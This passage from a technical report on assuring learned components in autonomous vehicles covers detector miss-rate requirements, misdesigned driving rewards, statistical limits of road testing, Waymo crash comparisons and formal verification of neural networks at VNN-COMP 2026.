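where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 images. P reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings P down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The choice of formula matters here. The earlier study used a different probability distribution and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections, which by Pai's formula would give about twice the permitted failure rate.

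Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements, which developers must then verify with real, correlated sequences. This is reasonable as long as developers also test the limit per taxi operation. If misses were fully correlated, a network that met the limit of 0.1 per image would fail to detect 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai also leaves out false detections, and says that this makes its requirements too optimistic.

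### Average error and rare cases

Training usually minimises the average loss over all the training data, so a mistake in a common situation counts as much as a mistake in a rare and dangerous one. Suppose the training data contain 99,000 people in plain view and 1,000 who step out from behind parked vehicles. The developers can choose between two invented networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
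| Misses among people in plain view | 2% (1,980) | 3% (2,970) |
| Misses among people stepping out | 40% (400) | 5% (50) |
| All misses | 2.4% (2,380) | 3.0% (3,020) |
| Score if each person stepping out counts ten times | 5,980 | 3,470 |

Training for the lowest average would produce network A, although it misses eight times as many people who step out. The driver also has the least time to see these people.

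The National Academies committee recommends cost-sensitive learning, in which some errors count for more than others. In this example, network B has the lower total if a missed person who steps out counts more than about 2.8 times as much as one in plain view. Choosing the weight involves a judgement about how much harm to accept and who bears it. A very large weight could also make the network report pedestrians wherever there are parked cars, which would cause ghost braking. Weighting the same 1,000 images more heavily does not add any new people to them.

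An average also depends on where the car drives. On a street where 20 per cent of pedestrians step out from behind vehicles, network A would miss 9.6 per cent of all pedestrians and network B 3.4 per cent. The committee therefore wants developers to set a separate accuracy requirement for each scenario. For future benchmarks, it proposes measuring risk as harm multiplied by probability and keeping this below a limit across a range of scenario mixes. It warns that a single model trained to cope with every mix may become very conservative and perform poorly. It lists learning algorithms for this purpose as another research gap.

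### Rewards as specifications

In some systems, a learned component also decides how to drive. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning, usually in a simulator. The software tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the return, which is the total reward for a drive. The reward function takes the place of the specification because nobody provides the correct action for each situation.

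Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten in depth. Only one of the ten described its training problem thoroughly, so they relied mostly on help from the papers' authors. One of the eight sanity checks they developed for reward functions compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

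The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, contains one of these reward functions:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the progress towards the destination in metres, and Δv is the change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 1 km and a speed of 60 km/h. A successful drive earns 1,000 for distance and 3 for speed, a total of 1,003. A car that crashes halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, even if the crash destroys it, while a parked car earns 0.

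The crash also scores higher than a safe but very slow drive. CARLA limits a drive to the time the route would take at 10 km/h, which is six minutes for 1 km. A car driving safely at 4 km/h covers 400 metres in that time and scores about 400, roughly 100 less than the car that crashes. Just 0.02 millimetres of extra progress offsets the penalty for destroying the car.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 would reduce the return for the crash to −499, so the parked car would now score higher. But a car that reached its destination once in three trips and crashed on the other two would have an average return slightly above zero, so it would still outscore the parked car. The penalty would have to be about 100 million for the two to score equally at one crash per 100,000 km.

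Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the two published reward functions that ranked the parked car above the crash. The stricter one broke even at about one crash per kilometre. By their rough estimate, that is 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk teenager's.

A large penalty can disrupt training because a car that still drives badly may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value. They distinguish these temporary aids from the real specification, which should not depend on how well the car currently drives.

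At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in the centre of the lane, in addition to the outcomes that matter. This can backfire, for example when a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the papers examined in depth used shaping, and none of them explicitly separated it from the true reward. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards said they adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. A reward adjusted this way may work in the situations they tried but fail in others.

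The terms in a reward are also hard to weigh against each other because they measure different things, such as distance, collisions and passenger comfort. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money. US agencies already put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Using money would make the weights easier to justify, but it would also build an ethical judgement into the training.

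The review covers a small number of research projects, mostly in simulators, and does not show how companies train cars for public roads. Its returns also depend on assumptions such as the length of the route. More recent work suggests that the basic approach has changed little in research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that current models typically still use a weighted sum of terms, and warns that too many terms can send conflicting signals and obscure the main task. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that earlier rewards treated safety too simply. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among other terms, a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a car would also receive while parked.

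*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) replaced the long sum of reward terms with a reward based mainly on how much of the route the car completes. A traffic infraction either ends the drive or reduces the credit for the route. The resulting model clearly outperformed other reinforcement learning methods with more complex rewards on a CARLA benchmark. A simpler reward is easier to check, but it can still have the flaw that Knox and colleagues found. For example, if a crash only ended the drive, a car that crashed halfway would keep its credit for half the route and score higher than a parked car, which would earn nothing.

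## How much testing would show that a learned component is reliable enough?

The braking car now has a testable requirement. It may fail to detect a pedestrian in time in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. The lower the failure rate its developers want to demonstrate, the more testing they need, and the rates that safety engineers often demand require an enormous amount.

### Why 97 per cent and one in a billion are hard to compare

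The best image classifier that the National Academies committee cites gives the right answer for 97.0 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. The committee compares this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Taken at face value, the classifier's error rate is 30 million times too high. The committee concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap alone, so engineers have to design systems that are more reliable than their learned parts, for example by adding radar.

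The two figures measure different things, though comparing them still conveys the scale of the problem. The 97.0 per cent is a rate per image. The committee gives no unit for 10⁻⁹, but in aviation this is usually the limit for catastrophic failures per flight hour. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces the limit to aviation rules, which require such failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Together, the aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights averaging about 90 minutes, so the limit is roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour.

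The braking car takes ten images a second, so a network that got 3 per cent of them wrong would make 1,080 errors an hour. Most of these would do no harm, because the car has about 26 images in which to notice each pedestrian. ImageNet also counts confusing two breeds of dog as an error. To estimate braking failures per hour from the error rate per image, engineers would have to know how often the errors combine into a failure to brake.

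There is no agreed target for cars. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate of American drivers at a little over 10 per billion miles and consider a target of one death per billion miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour (they give 4 × 10⁻⁷, apparently by mistake). They doubt that the public would accept even that target. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there cause ten times as many. A car 100 times safer than human drivers would have a fatal accident rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, close to the aviation limit.

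### The rule of three

Suppose the braking car fails with probability p in each encounter with a pedestrian, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper limit, testers look for the value of p at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

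p ≈ 3/n

To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the developers need 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the true rate were higher, a test of this length would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 encounters in total, and if two occur, about 63,000.

Testers could run 30,000 encounters on a test track or in a large simulator. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by the same rule would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 340 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 115,000 years supports a weaker claim, that the system has about an even chance of running for the next billion hours without a failure.

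In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, made this calculation for road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving at 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

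Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes much more driving than showing that it is as good. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that showing a 20 per cent improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and the better fleet about 44. Over a tenth of the distance, the numbers would be 5.5 and 4.4, and chance would easily hide the difference. The paper also objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo used a normal distribution in such estimates, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

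Testing is difficult mostly because the outcomes of interest are rare, so one response is to count more common ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. By his reading of RAND's graph, a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. His argument assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers. A car that avoided minor collisions but sometimes failed to brake for pedestrians could have few crashes and many deaths. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would also have to encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

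### Can anything shorten the test?

Software engineers asked whether they could avoid such tests long before neural networks became common in vehicles. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the main alternatives. One was to fit a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the lengthening intervals between failures as developers remove faults. They found that this approach still required far too much testing to reach extreme reliability.

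Another approach was to run separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each program takes just 300,000 hours. But this figure for joint failures holds only if the programs fail independently, and testers would have to run both together for billions of hours to confirm it. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not justify the assumption of independence, and that the other arguments for it were not strong enough.

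Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50 per cent. A thousand hours of testing is therefore weak evidence about the next million. They judged that other evidence, such as good development practice and experience with earlier products, could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

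Aircraft software nevertheless has a very good record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by the evidence that engineers have before they start testing. Requirements, reviews and analysis give them reason to believe that the software contains no dangerous faults at all, and conservative Bayesian inference shows how much this belief is worth. Let θ be their confidence that the system has no such faults. If it does have faults, let x be the chance that it still gets through n hours without a failure. After n hours without a failure, and assuming a constant failure rate, the chance of another n is

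P = (θ + (1 − θ)x²) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

Nobody knows x, so the method conservatively uses the value that makes P smallest. With θ = 0.95, P is at least 98.7 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent when nobody knows anything about the system. Even with θ = 0.5, it is at least 83 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that engineers who are 95 per cent confident beforehand can expect a system that has run for n hours to run for another 10n. By the same calculation, the chance of this is at least 96 per cent.

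Introducing aircraft gradually reduces the testing further. A whole fleet flies a billion hours over its lifetime, but the few aircraft in service in the first year fly perhaps 100,000 hours in total. With strong prior confidence in the system, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that first year, and ten copies could complete them in six weeks. The first year's flights then provide the evidence for the next year, when the fleet flies more hours. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping, and it relies on the same system staying in service throughout.

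This works less well for a learned component because its developers lack the prior confidence. The pedestrian detector misses some people in the test images, so its developers know it has faults. Their confidence that it has none is therefore zero, and the formula guarantees nothing. They could instead claim that its failure rate per encounter is probably below some small limit. Statisticians can use such a claim in a similar way, but the developers would need grounds for it. Because traditional assurance methods don't suit learned components well, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems containing them may not qualify for this kind of inference.

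### When the bound is valid

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble actual use, the trials are independent and the system stays the same. Each condition can be violated without anyone noticing, because the test still ends with no failures.

Suppose the detector fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters with children and never with adults, and only 1 in 100 people in the test is a child. The 30,000 encounters then include 300 with children, and the detector has a 74 per cent chance of passing the test without a failure. On a street beside a school, where half the pedestrians are children, it will fail in 1 in 2,000 encounters, which is five times the limit. The calculation was correct for the mix of people in the test. The National Academies committee regards such distribution shifts as inevitable in real applications.

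Encounters that are too alike are not independent. Suppose that the detector always fails to recognise 1 person in 1,000, perhaps because of what they wear, and the testers hire 100 people and film each of them 300 times. That also makes 30,000 encounters, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the detector can recognise all 100 people. A detector ten times worse than the requirement would usually pass, because the useful n is closer to 100 than to 30,000.

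The last condition is the hardest to meet in practice because developers constantly improve their software and, strictly speaking, testing has to start over with each new version.

### Simulation and rare scenarios

Most kilometres of driving are uneventful, so testers can save time by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once every 10,000 km. If the car brakes without a failure in 3,000 varied tests of this scenario, its failure rate there is probably below 1 in 1,000, so the scenario should cause less than one failure per 10 million km. The car would have to drive about 30 million km on the road to encounter the scenario 3,000 times. Testers can repeat this for other scenarios and add up the failure rates, weighted by how often each scenario occurs.

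The saving depends on knowing how often each scenario occurs. If children run out every 1,000 km, the true risk could be ten times the estimate. The list of scenarios also has to be complete, since the estimate leaves out the risk from any scenario nobody thought of. Simulated images must also be realistic enough that the network makes the same mistakes on them as it does on the road. A simulated street may convince a person even if its textures or shadows differ from real ones in ways that affect the network.

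*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that creates ordinary traffic continuously instead of replaying fixed scenarios, so it can estimate a crash rate. Its developers tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs over 936 hours. They estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 2,000 times their figure for an average human driver. The simulation alone cannot show whether the software drives badly, the simulated traffic is harsher than real traffic, or both. The developers gave the planner the true positions of all surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the result does not measure how often a learned detector would miss something.

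Testers can also reconstruct real accidents. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own system in place of one of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These are Waymo's own results, and because they cover situations in which people crashed, they can't reveal crashes that only an automated system would cause.

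### What driverless fleets have shown

The best evidence against pessimism about learned components comes from Waymo's taxis, which by the end of June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 per cent that are never reported to the police.

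On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. They had 7 crashes in which a pedestrian was injured, where human drivers would have had 93. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data, but the company chose the comparison and supplied the mileage.

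The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, carried out its own analysis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in the first four of these cities. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, so the three authors read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo. For human drivers, they used state crash records covering 222 billion miles, again without freeways. A ratio of 1 in this table would mean that Waymo's cars and human drivers crashed equally often per mile:

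| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Crashes involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Fatal crashes | 0 | 0 | Not given |

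The overall reduction of 68 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. It varied between cities, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it had only two crashes there. The study's funding and its interpretation of the reports were independent of Waymo, but it relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and two of its authors had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

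Insurance claims offer another comparison that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. The study found that Waymo's vehicles had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison included only newer cars with modern driver assistance, so Waymo's advantage is not mostly due to older cars in the human-driven group.

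### Objections to the comparisons

Injuries fell partly because many driverless cars had nobody inside to be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect from the federal reports of all driverless operators. Among crashes that involved at least a moderate injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, 28 per cent of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when only occupied cars were counted. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash leads to injury. The paper is a single-author preprint, and occupied cars may drive on different routes and at different times from empty ones.

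Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to everyone involved, inside or outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also down by 82 per cent. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of the benefit, although the exact reduction in injuries is still uncertain.

Another problem with the federal data is that counting tows exaggerates the severity of automated cars' crashes, because companies tow a car whenever it cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. With tows included, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of the driverless total as of the human one. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle,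 no reversing crashes remained in the sample.

Critics also question the comparison with the average human driver. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a fleet safe. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard far too low and suggests that the weaker result in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message of December 2025, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written books on automated vehicle safety, objects to comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk driving. He adds that a good overall rate can hide new risks for particular groups and negligent driving in particular situations.

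The IIHS study could not fully match the driving conditions of Waymo's cars and human drivers. Its human figures come from whole urban areas, while Waymo drove in parts of them. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can say how much this difference affects the comparison. Waymo's location weighting addresses part of this problem, but not differences in time of day.

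### Which outcomes the data can settle

It is settled that Waymo's fleet has had lower rates of police-reportable crashes and of injuries of any severity than average human drivers in its cities. Even at the least favourable ends of the IIHS confidence intervals, Waymo's rates are less than half the human rates, and studies with different methods agree. The larger set of miles now also shows fewer injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, for whom the IIHS sample was too small.

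The evidence is close to settling that Waymo's cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human rate would predict, a 94.8 per cent reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, if the human rate is correct. The count could rise because Waymo leaves a case out of this category until it obtains the police report, but it would have to rise more than tenfold to erase the difference. No independent team has yet repeated this result on the full mileage.

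It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than cars driven by people. Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly equal the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation required a single unchanged system, conditions like those of American driving as a whole, and no deaths. Waymo combines many versions of its software and compares only city streets. It does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a reliable comparison. At the rate for human drivers in the IIHS study, cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo could show a lower rate at the usual 95 per cent level only if its cars had been in no more than one fatal crash.

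Other companies do not publish comparable mileage, so their crash rates are unknown at every severity. IIHS warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current federal data are inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

These results also don't show how reliable any learned component is on its own, because they concern complete vehicles, in which several kinds of sensor, conventional software and remote staff can make up for a detector's mistakes. They do not contradict Butler and Finelli, because human drivers crash often enough for a large fleet to measure an improvement, while a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is far lower. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, at an average of 25 miles per hour, come to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, almost 300 times aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. The comparison is loose because other drivers may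 have caused some of these crashes and a serious injury is less severe than the loss of an airliner.

Waymo's total mileage grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it will pass 500 million miles during 2027, a distance over which human drivers would be in about 11 fatal crashes. If Waymo's vehicles had been in four or fewer by then, that would be clear evidence that their fatal crash rate over the fleet's whole history was lower than that of human drivers, though much of that distance would have been driven by software no longer in use.

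## Can a neural network be proved safe?

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification covers every input in a stated set at once. It means proving that a network f gives an acceptable output for all of them:

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

Here X is the set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs. The two-neuron network that classifies objects by height is small enough to verify by hand. For an object h metres tall, it reports a pedestrian if y = a − 2b exceeds 0.5, with a = max(0, h − 1) and b = max(0, h − 2). Suppose its developers want to prove that it detects everyone between 1.6 and 2.2 metres tall. Up to 2 metres, b is 0, so y = h − 1, which is at least 0.6. Above 2 metres, y = (h − 1) − 2(h − 2) = 3 − h, which is at least 0.8. Both values exceed 0.5, so these two calculations prove the property for all of the infinitely many heights in the range.

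If the developers extend the range down to 1.1 metres, the proof fails and they get a counterexample, such as the 1.2-metre child with y = 0.2. A verification tool either finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer. A tool is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

### Solving over on and off states

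The function max(0, z) is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A unit is off when its input z is negative, in which case it outputs 0, and on when z is positive, in which case it outputs z. Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, and a standard method called linear programming can find its smallest and largest output. An exact tool could do this for every combination of states, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

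Guy Katz and colleagues avoided most of these combinations in *Reluplex* (2017). Their algorithm extends simplex, a common algorithm for linear programming. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it lets the input and output of a ReLU unit contradict each other temporarily, then repairs the contradictions. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it has to. If every case is impossible, no counterexample exists and the property holds. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used the algorithm, describes it as sound and complete and notes that it can often ignore many of the units.

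Another exact method, mixed-integer programming, gives each unit a variable δ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four constraints force the output r to equal ReLU(z):

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ, r ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

A general-purpose solver then searches for values of δ that violate the property. In the worst case, it still has to try an exponential number of combinations.

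### Bound propagation

A faster approach is to calculate limits on each unit's output, layer by layer, without working out the exact states. Take the formula

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

for x between 0 and 1. The true output is always 0. With simple interval bounds, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct, but they are too loose to prove even that y is less than 0.5. The calculation has lost the information that both terms depend on the same x.

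Linear bounds keep that information by expressing each unit's output in terms of x. Because x is never negative here, both units are on, and y = x − x = 0. But for a network with L layers of n units, linear bounds can need around L²n³ multiplications, while interval bounds need roughly Ln². With six layers of 50 units, that is 4.5 million multiplications compared with 15,000.

Linear bounds are no longer exact if a unit can be either on or off. Let x range from −1 to 1 instead. ReLU(x) then lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2, and on or above the line αx for any α between 0 and 1. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

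y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

If α is 0 or 1, this limit reaches 1, which is no better than the interval bound. If α is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 for every x, and by the same reasoning y is at least −0.5. Adjusting the slopes for the tightest bounds halves the error, but no choice of α removes it.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the remaining imprecision. If the first unit is on, x cannot be negative, so the second unit is on too and y = x − x = 0. If the first unit is off, so is the second, and y = 0 − 0 = 0.

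On a larger network, a branch-and-bound tool first calculates bounds for the whole input set. If these do not settle whether the property holds, the tool picks a unit whose state is uncertain, splits it into two cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. It drops the cases that are settled and splits the rest again. In the worst case, each round doubles the number of cases, so 30 rounds would produce about a billion.

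Tools can also split the input range. In the original example, cutting the range from 0 to 1 into k equal pieces shrinks the interval bounds to −1/k and 1/k, so it takes 100 pieces to show that y is within 0.01 of zero. A network with five inputs, each cut as finely, would need 10 billion pieces. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, while splitting on the units' states is more practical for images.

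### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. According to *MLEAP Final Report*, a 2024 study by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the system is meant to keep intruders out of a protected zone around the aircraft. Its advice comes from large lookup tables, which the networks learn to reproduce. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units and takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the drone and an intruder. It scores each of five possible pieces of advice, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

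Because the networks have so few inputs, and each input has a physical meaning, engineers can write properties that cover whole regions of airspace. For example, a network must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Checking the first four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

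In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure means that the network violates the property for at least one combination of inputs, not that a collision would occur.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run all of them on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups.

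The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of all the problems concerned small sentence classifiers, all of which it solved; without them, its share was 91 per cent. These are its results on six of the other groups:

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
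|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes on average | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
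| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The power grid networks predict how much each generator should produce. The properties to prove about them come from physics and equipment ratings, for example that no transmission line exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance. As with ACAS Xu, engineers can state these properties exactly.

The share of problems solved depends heavily on how people chose them. For the CIFAR-100 and vision transformer groups, the proposers removed images that simple bounds could already verify. Branch and bound makes a large difference on the remaining images. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, found only 544 proofs in the main track, although it also ran without a graphics processor.

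### Can the tools be trusted?

Verification tools have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one for α,β-CROWN. Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is wrong, but a false proof may go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. False proofs would be hard to catch in that group because its proposers had removed images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

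Rounding can also undermine a correct proof, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the computer in the car rounds numbers. Rueß and Burton warn that verifying a model of the network can miss such implementation faults. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules for this reason. They had previously accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both have counted as correct.

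### Including the physical dynamics

Each action a controller takes changes its next input, so a proof about its output alone does not show that the vehicle stays safe. Closed-loop verification analyses the network together with equations for the physical system. A verification tool starts with a set of possible states, calculates all the actions the network could take, then all the states these could lead to, and repeats this for each time step. If none of the sets contains a collision, the system is safe for the period analysed.

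Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall, with x between 0 and 1, and its controller moves it forward by half of ReLU(x) in each step. The new distance is

x′ = x − 0.5 ReLU(x)

The robot covers half the remaining distance at each step, so it never hits the wall. After three steps it is at most 0.125 metres away. Interval bounds give a range of −0.5 to 1 metre after the first step, −1 to 1 after the second and −1.5 to 1 after the third, which wrongly includes positions beyond the wall. The error grows because each step starts from the loose bounds of the previous one. CORA and NNV, two tools that support closed-loop verification, therefore use shapes that preserve linear relations between variables.

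Engineers can avoid following a system's behavior step by step if they find a set of safe states that the system never leaves. The robot moves from any distance between 0 and 1 to a distance between 0 and 0.5, which is inside the original range, so one calculation proves safety for all time. Rueß and Burton set the same condition for emergency braking, EB(S) ⊆ S.

The competition included two groups of this kind. In one, the networks were safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, and the tools had to check the whole state space. Of the 12 problems, the winner proved six and found counterexamples for the other six. The other group concerned the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a four-propeller drone. The winner solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. A small trained network modeled the quadrotor's dynamics, so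 the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network matches its physics.

For the braking car, the state could consist of the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian, and a proof could cover every combination of the two. But the controller gets the distance from a camera image, and no equation describes all the images that a pedestrian 30 metres away could produce.

### Proofs about images

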